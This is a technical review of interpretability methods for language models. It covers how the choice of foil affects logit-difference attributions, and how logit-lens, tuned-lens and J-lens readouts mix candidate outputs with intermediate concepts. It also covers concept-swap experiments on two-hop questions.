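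If a feature writes the vector w, its direct contribution to the logit difference is w·u(A) − w·u(B), or w·[u(A) − u(B)]. Any constant that the feature adds to all the logits cancels.

### One edit with opposite effects against two foils

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, found a neuron whose effect on an answer changes sign depending on the foil. They asked Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to pick a whole number from 1 to 30. All thirty answers are valid, so changing the answer can't make it wrong. They searched the later layers for neurons that influence the choice and chose one in an MLP. They added a fixed amount to its activation at the last position before the answer.

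The table gives the results for one prompt, "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." Each probability is a share of the total probability of the thirty numbers.

| | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 17 | 0.596 | 0.492 |
| Probability of 15 | 0.404 | 0.507 |
| Probability of 23 | 0.00000018 | 0.00000010 |
| Log-odds of 17 against 15 | 0.390 | −0.030 |
| Log-odds of 17 against 23 | 15.03 | 15.43 |

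The edit multiplied the odds of 17 against 23 by about 1.5 and the odds of 17 against 15 by about 0.66. It also made 17 less likely overall and changed the model's answer from 17 to 15. A researcher who chose 23 as the foil would have concluded that raising this neuron's activation favours 17.

The model writes a two-digit number one digit at a time, which helps to explain the reversal. The edit made 2 less likely relative to 1 as the first digit, which favours 17 over 23. After a 1, it also made 5 more likely relative to 7, which favours 15 over 17.

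The two opposite effects also appeared with other prompts. The edit lowered the odds of 17 against 15 in all eighteen related prompts that Huang and Liu used. For 17 against 23, they predicted in advance that raising the activation would favour 17 and lowering it would favour 23. The effect went in the predicted direction in 34 of 36 tests and was too small to count in the other two.

Huang and Liu picked this prompt because its answer had switched, and they chose the comparison with 15 after seeing the results. Before the edit, the log-odds of 17 against 15 were only 0.39 on this prompt, while the median absolute value over the eighteen prompts was about 20. An edit of this size could change the answer only if the choice was already nearly even. When they later applied slightly larger edits to a new prompt with a wide margin, the odds moved in the same direction but the answer remained 17.

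They also tested whether the neuron normally accounts for differences in the model's choices by replacing its activation with the value it took under a different instruction, such as one asking for a uniformly random number. On average, this closed less than 2% of the gap between the two sets of probabilities in each of three related models. So the edit shows that the neuron can shift the balance between 17 and 15, but there's little evidence that it explains why the model usually prefers 17.

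### Measures in patching experiments

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared outcome measures for activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In one experiment, they tested where GPT-2 XL processes the subject of a factual prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They corrupted the subject, restored the original MLP activations one token at a time, and compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total at its middle tokens.

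| How they spoiled the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced it with a similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to it | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio above 1 means that the last token mattered more. With random noise, the choice of measure therefore determines which part of the subject appears more important. One likely reason is that probability exaggerates effects when the answer is already competitive. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.76, but only from 0.001 to 0.007 if the token starts out that improbable.

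Probability also makes it hard to find components that work against the answer. Zhang and Nanda looked for these in GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the model should write "Mary". Earlier work had identified two attention heads that lower the score of the correct name. In the spoiled runs, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which was too little to stand out from the other heads. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and they detected neither head. The logit difference has no lower limit, and they detected both heads with it in both versions.

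Logits do not always reveal opposing components. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that its own method, which traces credit backwards from a single logit, misses these same heads, and suggests working from probabilities as one remedy. Zhang and Nanda's argument applies to interventions where the answer's probability has little room to fall, and they measured the difference between two logits rather than a single logit.

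They also recommend the logit difference because it removes effects shared by both candidates. Suppose an attention head raises the logits of all names equally. With "John" as the foil for "Mary", the head's contribution cancels, so a search for components that favour one name over the other won't pick it up. This is useful for explaining why the model wrote "Mary" rather than "John", but it hides part of the reason the model wrote a name at all.

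Researchers can also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution has moved from the original. It too revealed both opposing heads, and it requires no foil, but it doesn't show which tokens became more or less likely.

### Neurons that change confidence

Some components affect the probability of A without favouring any particular token. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied two kinds in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. One kind, entropy neurons, had already been discovered by other researchers. These neurons are in the last layer and have unusually large output weights, but they have almost no direct effect on the logits because they write in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero.

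Entropy neurons influence the output through the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its size. An entropy neuron makes the vector larger, so the division shrinks everything else in it and the logits move closer together. If this halved the logits in the constructed case to 1.0, 0.75 and 0, A's probability would fall from 0.574 to 0.466 and C's would rise from 0.078 to 0.171. The order of the tokens would stay the same.

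Stolfo and colleagues confirmed this mechanism by replacing a neuron's activation with its average value, once with the rescaling free to change and once with it held fixed. Holding the rescaling fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, in some cases removing most of the neuron's effect. They also found entropy neurons in several other model families, including a LLaMA 2 model with 7 billion parameters.

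Direct logit attribution treats the scale as fixed, so it assigns these neurons almost nothing. An ablation does detect their effect, but the result is easy to misread. Halving the logits lowers p(A) and cuts the difference between A and B from 0.5 to 0.25, so the neuron appears to favour B. In a context where B had the higher logit, the same neuron would appear to favour A. A researcher can test whether the effect is only a change of scale by repeating the ablation with the scale fixed, or by checking whether the logit differences for many pairs of tokens all shrink by the same proportion.

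The other kind, the token frequency neuron, raises or lowers each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This moves the output towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which the model tends to default to when it is uncertain. Subtracting a foil doesn't cancel this effect unless the two tokens are about equally common. If A is a rare word and the foil is a common one, the neuron would seem to favour one concept over the other, even though its effect depends only on frequency.

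### Choosing foils

The choice of foil should depend on the research question. For the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the foil "football" isolates whatever made the model choose basketball among sports, and the features for "say a sport" largely cancel. If the foil isn't a sport, those features no longer cancel. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make a parallel point about choosing the second prompt in a patching experiment. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching will find components that distinguish the two people but not those that make the answer a country, because the model needs them equally for both prompts.

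If the aim is to explain the output, the foil should also be an answer the model might plausibly give. Huang and Liu's comparison of 17 with 23 gave a consistent result, but the model's probability of answering 23 was below one in a million. When answers are several tokens long, the comparison should be made at the first token where they differ, which for 17 and 15 is the second digit. The cause of the difference may still lie earlier. Huang and Liu, for example, made their edit before the model had written either digit.

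When several foils are plausible, it is safest to report the feature's contribution against each. If a feature favours A against every other token, it must also raise A's probability, and the choice of foil affects only the size of the effect. If the sign differs between foils, as it did for 17, a statement that the feature "supports A" is incomplete without the foil.

When there are very many foils, it helps to group them. Yin and Neubig took 10,000 words as foils for the same target and clustered those for which GPT-2 relied on similar parts of the text. For the target "black", one cluster consisted largely of other colours and another of words such as "Asian", "English" and "Italian". The two clusters correspond to different questions about why the model wrote "black", and averaging over all the foils would have mixed them up.

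If the groups are known in advance, a researcher can compare their average logits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compares words for living and non-living things this way. Because many irrelevant words with low logits might dilute the average, the paper also tests an average of only the highest-scoring words in each group and a version based on probabilities. It keeps the full average because that was stable across models, while the probabilities fell within a narrow range. This kind of average describes a preference between categories, but it may reveal little about a particular output because it gives a word the model would never produce the same weight as one it nearly produced.

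Sometimes there is no natural foil, as when a model continues a story and hundreds of words would fit. The log-odds of A against everything else, log[p(A)/(1 − p(A))], are a reasonable choice in such cases. They weight the alternatives by probability, as log p(A) does, and always move in the same direction as p(A). The feature that adds 1 to A and 3 to B contributes −0.50 to the log-odds. This figure combines a disadvantage against B with an advantage against C, so it helps to also list the feature's contributions against the few most likely unchosen candidates.

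A researcher can check whether a measure tracks the behaviour being studied before using it to look for causes. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) does this for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number in a prompt to pull a numerical estimate towards it. It measures the logit difference between the correct answer and the answer nearest the anchor in a multiple-choice question. In all four models tested, the anchor shifted this difference in the expected direction on average. But the correlation between this shift and the shift in the model's overall estimate ranged from 0.75 in one Llama base model to 0.18 in the instruction-tuned model. In that model, a feature that strongly affects the logit difference may have little effect on how far the anchor moves the estimate.

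## Reading intermediate layers when several outputs are in play

Researchers often use readouts to find features before measuring their effects. A readout is a ranked list of vocabulary tokens computed from an intermediate activation at one layer and position. Unchosen candidates often rank near the top of these lists, for reasons that depend on how the readout works.

### The logit lens

Hugging Face's *J-Space* gives the formula for the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer:

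logit lens(h) = softmax(U norm(h))

Here h is the residual stream vector at the chosen layer, norm is the model's final rescaling, and U is the unembedding matrix. At layer 30, the readout shows what the model would predict if it skipped all later layers.

Since a token's final logit is a sum of contributions from all the layers, the logit lens computes the same sum but stops early (leaving the rescaling aside). Suppose the constructed case comes from a model with 48 layers:

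| Token | Sum after layer 30 | Added by layers 31 to 48 | Final logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

B is the top word in the readout at layer 30. The later layers add a little to B's support but more to A's, so A finishes first and B second. A researcher who took B for an early step towards A would be misreading a competing output.

The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same direction to represent a given word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 Anthropic study by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, describes this assumption as reasonable in late layers but increasingly wrong in earlier ones. Other lenses therefore transform the activation before applying the output step.

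### The tuned lens

The tuned lens learns a linear transformation for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(U norm(Mh + c))

To train a tuned lens, a researcher runs the model on a large body of text and adjusts the matrix M and the vector c until the readout matches the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. A perfect tuned lens would reproduce those probabilities at every layer, giving A 0.574, B 0.348 and C 0.078. B would come second at each layer because the lens is trained to match the final output, where B is second.

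Training the tuned lens can also make a word appear in its readout before the model has computed it. On prompts that require an unwritten intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, suggests that this happens because a fitted map learns what an activation usually leads to by the final layer, including anything later layers compute from it. So if activations about spiders often lead to the answer "8", the map can learn to read "spider" as "8". A candidate answer in a tuned-lens readout may therefore be a good prediction of the output without being present at that layer.

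### The J-lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses derivatives in place of a trained prediction. Gurnee and colleagues consider a tiny change to the activation h at position t, and calculate how it would change the final-layer vector at that position and at every later one. For tiny changes the relationship is linear, so a matrix called the Jacobian describes it completely. The entry in row i and column j is the change in the final vector's i-th number for each unit of change in h's j-th number. Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts resembling the model's training text:

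J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(U norm(Jh))

Each layer has its own J. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens reduces to the logit lens.

The LessWrong post *Anthropic's J-Lens* describes how to compute the Jacobian one row at a time. The software sets the gradient to 1 at a single coordinate of the final vector, at all the target positions at once, and propagates it back to the chosen layer. A residual stream of 1,600 numbers therefore needs 1,600 backward passes per prompt. A thousand prompts may be more than necessary, since according to the *Review*, the original study's comparisons show that ten work almost as well.

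Multiplying h by J and then taking the dot product with B's unembedding column u(B) gives the same result as taking the dot product of h with a fixed direction, v(B) = Jᵀu(B). A high score for B therefore means that, averaged over many texts, moving an activation in this direction makes the model more likely to say B now or later. A 128-token text has 8,256 pairs of positions where the second is at or after the first, and the two are the same in only 128 of them. So B may be a candidate for the next token or for one several words later, or something the model could mention but won't.

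The *Review* gives the example of a model processing the name "Michael Jordan". At the surname, the model retrieves "basketball" and also facts such as "Chicago", because any of them might be useful later. Both words may then appear in a readout even if the text that follows mentions neither.

The averaging also removes the details of the current prompt. If a later layer deletes the support for B in this run, J won't reflect the deletion, and B will still rank high at the earlier layer.

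### Asking a model to name an item

Gurnee and colleagues tested the connection between the J-lens and the output by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to think of an item in a category and then name it in one word. They used fourteen categories, including sports, countries and animals, and took the readout just before the answer. When they asked for a sport, "Soccer" ranked high in the readout and the model answered "Soccer".

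They also compared the readout's ranking of ten possible answers in each category with the ranking of the same answers by logit. The two rankings were usually highly correlated, especially in later layers. The readout therefore includes likely answers that the model doesn't give as well as the one it does, roughly in order of probability. If "Tennis" was the model's second choice, we should expect it to rank high in the readout whether or not its direction had any effect on the answer "Soccer".

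In a second experiment, they swapped the direction for the chosen item with the direction for another item in the category, at every position in the text. They used only replacement items from outside the model's ten most likely outputs. Swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby", and the new item entered the top five outputs in 88% of trials.

The swap was meant to show that the model's answer depends on these directions, and 88% is strong evidence that it does. But the swap gives Rugby's direction the strength that Soccer's had, so it doesn't measure what a weak Rugby component contributed to the answer "Soccer" in the original run. Attributing "Soccer" to that component would require measuring that contribution.

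A further test helps explain why candidates are so visible in the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues took a vector for each concept from the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" that concept, and split it into a part built from a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it put the new item in the top five on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same magnitude. The J-lens therefore picks out the small part of a concept's representation that lets the model name the concept, and an unchosen candidate is likely to have this part too.

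However, a word can appear in a readout without being a candidate output at that position. In another experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the direction for "lightning" while the model read the question, the model usually reported lightning at the point in its answer where it named the thought. The concept was also readable earlier in the answer, but the model didn't write "lightning" there, and the concept had essentially no effect on the words it did write.

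### Related words that appear together

Some words appear in a readout because they resemble a word that the model is using. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, the readout included "forty", but also 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". None of these numbers was about to appear in the text. The other numbers may reflect uncertainty about the count, or they may appear only because the directions for similar numbers overlap. The readout alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

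A single direction in an activation can give many outputs high scores if their directions overlap with it. Suppose the directions for "shark" and "whale" each have length 1 and a dot product of 0.8. If an activation consists of 5 times the shark direction and nothing else, "shark" scores 5 and "whale" scores 4, so "whale" would rank high even though the activation contains nothing specific to whales.

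Gurnee and colleagues saw the same pattern when the model read comma-separated lists of words. After the single word "shark", the readout included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, it was mostly animal names, including many that hadn't yet appeared in the list.

The test used lists of 80 words and counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 in any of the middle layers. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present within the first few items, including those the model hadn't read yet. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any given comma, and one or two in any single layer. When the list switched from animals to colours, the animals largely disappeared after the first colour.

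Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the category through the directions of its members, rather than recalling dozens of words separately. But an animal the model hasn't read is also a plausible next item in the list, so its presence may partly reflect prediction. On either account, "whale" probably appears because of shared support for animal names in general, as with the "say a sport" features in the Jordan prompt, and is not evidence of a separate whale feature.

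Sparse decomposition removes some of this redundancy. It approximates the activation as a sum of a few J-lens directions, each multiplied by a positive number. In the shark example it would return "shark" alone. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and that together they explain no more than 10% of the activation's variance. The decomposition isn't unique, because there are more tokens than dimensions, so a word's absence from it doesn't prove that the model isn't using the concept.

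### Early, middle and final layers

Gurnee and colleagues divide their models into three regions, numbering layers from 0 to 100 as percentages of the model's depth. Up to about layer 38, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. From about 38 to 92, which they call the workspace, the readouts contain abstract concepts that persist from one token to the next. In the last few layers, which they call motor layers, the readouts become predictions of the next token.

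In one of their examples, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout contained "orange", and sometimes "lemon", across a range of middle layers. In the final layers it switched to "edly", the next piece of the word. Someone who looked only at the middle layers might have attributed the copying to a fruit feature.

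They drew the boundaries using several measurements. The J-lens's accuracy at predicting the next token is near zero in the early layers, rises slowly through the workspace and then jumps in the last few layers. The persistence of the top word from one position to the next peaks in the middle layers and falls again at the end. These measurements all use the J-lens, so the early layers might seem empty only because of a limitation of the method.

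In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues located the first boundary without using the J-lens. They replaced the name of a country with a blend of two countries' input vectors, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This is evidence of a real change at that depth, but it concerns two interpretations of an input. The fourteen-category experiment shows that several possible outputs can remain visible together well after that layer.

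The boundary between workspace and motor layers is less well established. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they drew it partly after the fact and have no principled definition of the difference. They also say next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle layers, though less reliably than at the end. So a word found at layer 60 may be a candidate output rather than an intermediate step.

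The change in a word's rank across layers is more informative than its presence at one layer, but it can still be ambiguous. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the model needs 21 and then 42 before it can reach 49. In Claude Opus 4.5, all three numbers rose together in the J-lens ranking in the early workspace, which made the answer hard to tell from the steps towards it. They separated only around layer 71, where 21 reached first place, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 in the final layers.

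The percentages may also differ between models. The *Review*'s author and two collaborators repeated the layer comparison on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, and the workspace looked like two or three overlapping bands with less distinct edges.

### Top tokens settle in order

Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) asked in *Looking Beyond the Top-1* what a model does in its late layers, after its top prediction has stopped changing. They applied the logit lens at every layer of GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and recorded the layer at which each place in the output ranking became fixed. In one case, "toy" took first place for good at layer 44, "ball" second at layer 45 and "ribbon" third at layer 46.

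Over 60,000 tokens of news text, the first five places tended to settle in this order. The agreement was moderate, with many exceptions, but much stronger than chance. The analysis included only positions where the top token had settled within the first 85% of the layers, because otherwise too few layers would remain to study. A similar order appeared in an image classifier and, for the first three places, in a speech recogniser.

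They propose that the model finishes working on one rank before moving on to the next. As evidence, they used a simple classifier to predict from an activation which rank would settle next, with 91.4% accuracy against a chance level of 20%. They also made the top token settle earlier by inserting an activation from a position where the top token had already settled.

However, the order also appeared, up to fourth place, in an untrained GPT2-XL with random weights. Lioubashevski and colleagues take this as evidence that the order comes from the transformer architecture. A simpler explanation might account for part of the order. First place usually changes only when the top two tokens swap, while second place also changes when the second and third tokens swap. Second place therefore has more opportunities to change late, even if the model has no procedure for deciding ranks in turn.

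Whatever its cause, the order matters for attributions to late features. Suppose the model outputs token A, which took first place at layer 40, and a researcher finds a feature that becomes active at layer 44. That feature may have more to do with another token, B, rising to second place than with A. It could still have helped A stay first if other late components were pushing B up. It could also have lowered A's probability by raising B's logit, while leaving A first.

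### Separating predictions from concepts

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried to split the J-lens on Qwen3-8B into a part that predicts the next token and a part that shows the concepts in use. They measured the size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions and found that a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. Some of these pairs joined a position to itself or its neighbours, which suggested short-range prediction. Others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones, and the researchers associated these with concepts.

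They then rebuilt the J-lens from different subsets of pairs. To score prediction, they counted the consecutive layers, going back from the last, where the correct next token ranked first. To score concepts, they counted the combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate concept ranked in the top ten. The table gives averages over six tasks.

| Pairs used to build the J-lens | Prediction score | Concept score |
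|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Only a position with itself | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| All except a position with itself | 0.63 | 15.02 |
| The 20% with the largest effects | 1.00 | 22.14 |

Leaving out the same-position pairs cut the prediction score by a third and the concept score by a fifth. Keeping only those pairs preserved most of the concept score. So this split only partly separates the two kinds of information, and removing the next-token part of the J-lens wouldn't leave a list of concepts free of candidate outputs. Multi-step factual questions were an exception, since their concept score barely changed without the same-position pairs. Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished, and it covers only one model.

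### Features behind the words

The words in a readout also depend on the text used to fit the lens. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one J-lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same activations. In the open-weight model Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses' top tokens differed on 64 to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer, compared with 1 to 10% for two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language. For a Chinese prompt asking Qwen3.5-9B for the capital of the UK, the English lens returned "London" and the Chinese lens returned "伦敦" (London).

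If the model answered "伦敦" and a researcher was using the English lens, "London" could look like an unchosen candidate. To test whether such words have something in common, He and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the unembedding matrix itself. It describes each token's column as a combination of shared directions:

u(A) ≈ m + z₁(A)d₁ + z₂(A)d₂ + …

Here m is the average column, each d is a shared direction and each z is the token's weight on it. If ĥ is the activation after the lens has transformed it, feature i contributes the following amount to the difference between the scores of A and B:

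[zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)] × (ĥ·dᵢ)

Subtracting one token's score from the other's cancels the average column and any feature on which the two tokens have equal weight. In one example, the input describes a programmer who reproduced a crash and ends with "and filed a". The logit lens scores "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect". The feature contributions to this difference add up to 20.43, leaving a remainder of −0.06, and the largest come from features related to software defects.

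When the English and Chinese lenses disagreed about the top word, the same feature contributed most to both words' scores in 44% of cases on Qwen3.5-9B and about 60% on Ministral-3-8B. Different words in the two readouts can therefore express much the same content, and counting them as rivals would be wrong in those cases. But the top contributing features differed too often to assume that translations always share one.

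The decomposition is approximate, and it explains the lens's score rather than the model's computation. Across six models, it gave the correct sign and an error of less than half for 72 to 81% of the score differences tested.

### A failed replication and a partial one

The LessWrong post *J-Lens* reports that the logit lens outperformed the J-lens on GPT-2. The author, a self-described beginner, checked how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead. This second result challenges the J-lens more directly, because the J-lens is supposed to capture future outputs.

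Next-token prediction favours a lens that displays only candidate outputs over one that displays only intermediate steps, so a poor score in the middle layers doesn't by itself show that a lens is failing. The author also fitted the J-lens on 30 sequences and then on 150, though the result hardly changed. GPT-2 may be too small for this kind of correction to help. *R-lens*, an Alignment Forum post proposing a refinement of the J-lens for early layers, reports a substantial advantage over the J-lens in larger models but none in the smallest.

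The GPT-2 experiments also exposed a problem with scoring readouts by rank. With only the largest 1% of the entries in J kept, the J-lens appeared to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But its top-ranked token was always one of nine generic tokens, such as commas and spaces, whatever the prompt. Common tokens are often correct predictions, so a readout can score well by always ranking them highly. This bias could also make a common unchosen candidate look as though the activation specifically supported it.

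The attempt on Qwen 3.6 27B in the *Review*, which used 25 prompts and computed the Jacobians to the penultimate layer instead of the final one, was more successful. The tests with multilingual prompts and misspelled words replicated, and swapping items in the naming experiment had a weak effect in the expected direction. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of experimenter error or the model's weaker abilities. The author thinks the J-lens is useful for suggesting hypotheses, including in safety audits, but less suited to confirming them, and expects many false positives.

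### Marking the candidates in a readout

A researcher can guard against many of these mistakes by listing the candidate outputs before interpreting the readout. For the position being explained, a reasonable list follows the rule used for attribution graphs, which takes the most likely tokens until they reach 0.95 of the total probability or there are ten of them. The J-lens also reflects later outputs, so the researcher should make the same list for the next few positions. The candidates there depend on which tokens are sampled along the way, so sampling a few alternative continuations will reveal candidates that the actual run has already ruled out. Gurnee and colleagues take a similar precaution when they ablate J-lens directions, leaving intact the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens.

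The next step is to mark every word in the readout that matches the list, including translations, spelling variants and the first pieces of longer words. It is best to choose the layers and the cut-off rank in advance. In the experiment with unrelated words, accepting each word's best rank across all the middle layers raised the number counted as present from one or two to about six, and the same leniency makes a search for one particular word more likely to find it.

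The table shows how this might look for the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport. The readout is hypothetical.

| Word in the readout | On the list? | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| basketball | Yes, as the chosen output | Its direction drives the answer, or reflects an answer already determined elsewhere |
| baseball | Yes, as an unchosen candidate | By-product, rival or shared support |
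| NBA | Yes, a few tokens later | Preparation for later text, or a step towards "basketball" |
| sport | No | A step towards the answer, or an echo of the prompt |
| Chicago | No | A fact retrieved with the name, which the model may not use |

Words that aren't on the list need testing too, since "Chicago" might have no effect on the answer. A second readout from a lens fitted on different text can show which words depend on the fitting, and a readout from an unrelated prompt can show which words appear almost everywhere.

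The role of the marked words is undecided, and the researcher shouldn't delete them. In the question about Dallas, "Texas" could be on the list and still be the step that leads to "Austin".

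## Swapping concepts to tell an intermediate step from a candidate answer

A two-hop question requires a model to combine two facts. For example, to complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model can first work out that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then recall that his mother's name is Lula. Researchers call Stevie Wonder the bridge because he connects the two facts. If "Stevie" ranks high in a readout partway through the prompt, the model may be using the singer's identity to find his mother. But "Stevie" is also a candidate output at nearly the same point, because the text could continue "the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder, is".

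### Measuring recall where the name could come next

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested Meta's LLaMA-2 models on 45,595 prompts of this kind. They applied the logit lens to the activation at the last token of the description ("the singer of 'Superstition'") and recorded the log-probability of the first token of the bridge's name. They treat this log-probability as a measure of how strongly the model has recalled the bridge.

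They then changed the description so that it no longer fitted Stevie Wonder, for example to "the singer of 'Thriller'", and compared the scores. In the smallest model, the correct description gave the higher score in 71% of cases at the best layer, where chance would give 50%. That was layer 31, the last of the model's 32 layers (counted from 0), where the logit lens returns the model's next-token probabilities. At its peak, the recall score therefore measures how likely the model is to write "Stevie" next. When they changed the relation instead, to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", the figure peaked at 63% in layer 20, where the name could have a role other than as a candidate for the next token.

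Yang and colleagues also checked whether the score measures recall. They reasoned that a model that has recalled the singer should be more likely to write his name after a comma, so they shifted the activation in the direction that raises the score. In most middle and late layers, this made the name more likely after the comma more often than chance would predict. The check connects the score with Stevie Wonder, but only by showing that raising the score helps to produce his name as an output.

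Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether the model uses the name. They nudged the activation in the same way and checked whether the model's completion of the two-hop prompt became more like its completion of "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, it did so for 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, where chance is again 50%. The figure was much higher for some types of question. When the prompt identified a country by its anthem and asked for its president, it was at least 82% in all three model sizes. These results are evidence of an intermediate step because they measure the effect on a later output, not on the name itself. The evidence is modest on average, and the results show only the direction of the change, not its size.

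### The coordinate swap

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the study behind the J-lens, uses a larger and more specific change. The researcher replaces the bridge with a different entity and checks whether the final answer changes to match. Let h be the activation, v(s) the J-lens direction for the bridge, and v(t) the direction for its replacement. The swap has three steps:

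1. Find the numbers a and b for which a·v(s) + b·v(t) comes as close as possible to h. These are the two lens coordinates.
2. Exchange them, so that the replacement gets a and the bridge gets b.
3. Let the model continue from the new activation.

The new activation is:

h_new = h + (a − b)[v(t) − v(s)]

The swap leaves the part of h at right angles to both directions unchanged. In a constructed example with v(s) = (1, 0, 0), v(t) = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3.3, 0.4, 7), the coordinates are a = 3 and b = 0.5, and the swap gives (2.3, 2.4, 7). Fitting the two coordinates together matters because the directions overlap. The dot product of h with v(t) is 2.3, of which 1.8 comes from the bridge and only 0.5 from the replacement.

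Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the middle-layer readouts, although it was in neither the prompt nor the output. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

In their earlier experiment on naming an item, they measured the same word they swapped in. Here they measured a different word, the number of legs, which depends on the swapped concept. If "spider" had been only a candidate output, swapping it for "ant" should have made "ant" a likelier next word than "spider", but it should not have changed the answer from 8 to 6.

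They repeated the test on 50 two-hop prompts with known bridges, replacing each bridge with a random concept from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Failed swaps are harder to interpret. In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts that the prompt named, such as the country in "the capital of France is". Of 192 swaps, 76 succeeded, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in its J-lens direction, so there was little to exchange. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or it represents them in directions that the J-lens doesn't capture.

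In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) made a similar swap in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open-weight model from Google, at the single token that names the entity. To get an upper limit for comparison, they separately replaced the whole activation at that token with one from a prompt naming the new entity.

| Task | J-lens swap | Random change of the same size | Whole activation replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
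| Capital of a country | 73% | 0% | 99% |
| Company behind a product | 45% | 1% | 95% |
| Antonym of a word | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| French for an English word | 1% | 0% | 88% |

The last column shows that the model did use the word at that token in the antonym and translation tasks. The swap failed there because the J-lens directions were wrong for those words, which the J-lens ranked low at their own tokens. Zahedi and colleagues suggest checking for such low rankings before relying on a swap. They say a likely cause is that the J-lens averages over many contexts, which should make it work less well for words with many meanings. Such words did tend to rank lower in their data.

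### Does the replacement bring the answer with it?

J-lens directions overlap, so the direction for "ant" may point partly towards "6". In that case, swapping in "ant" would directly add some support for "6", even if the model didn't look up how many legs an ant has.

Gurnee and colleagues reply by comparing the depths at which two kinds of swap take effect. They swapped the bridges over various ranges of layers, then did the same with the answers, exchanging "8" for "6". They argue that if the bridge swap worked through a hidden answer, the two swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, on the trials where the swap succeeded, the bridge swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier.

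The bridge swap could take effect at earlier layers than the answer swap even if it worked through a hidden answer, because a coordinate swap only exchanges values that are already present. At a layer where the model hasn't yet computed "8", the coordinates for "8" and "6" are both likely to be small, so exchanging them does almost nothing. The coordinate for "spider" is already large at that layer, so swapping in "ant" adds a substantial amount of whatever the "ant" direction contains, including any "6". A better comparison would add only the amount of "6" that comes with "ant", at the same early layers, and check whether the answer changes.

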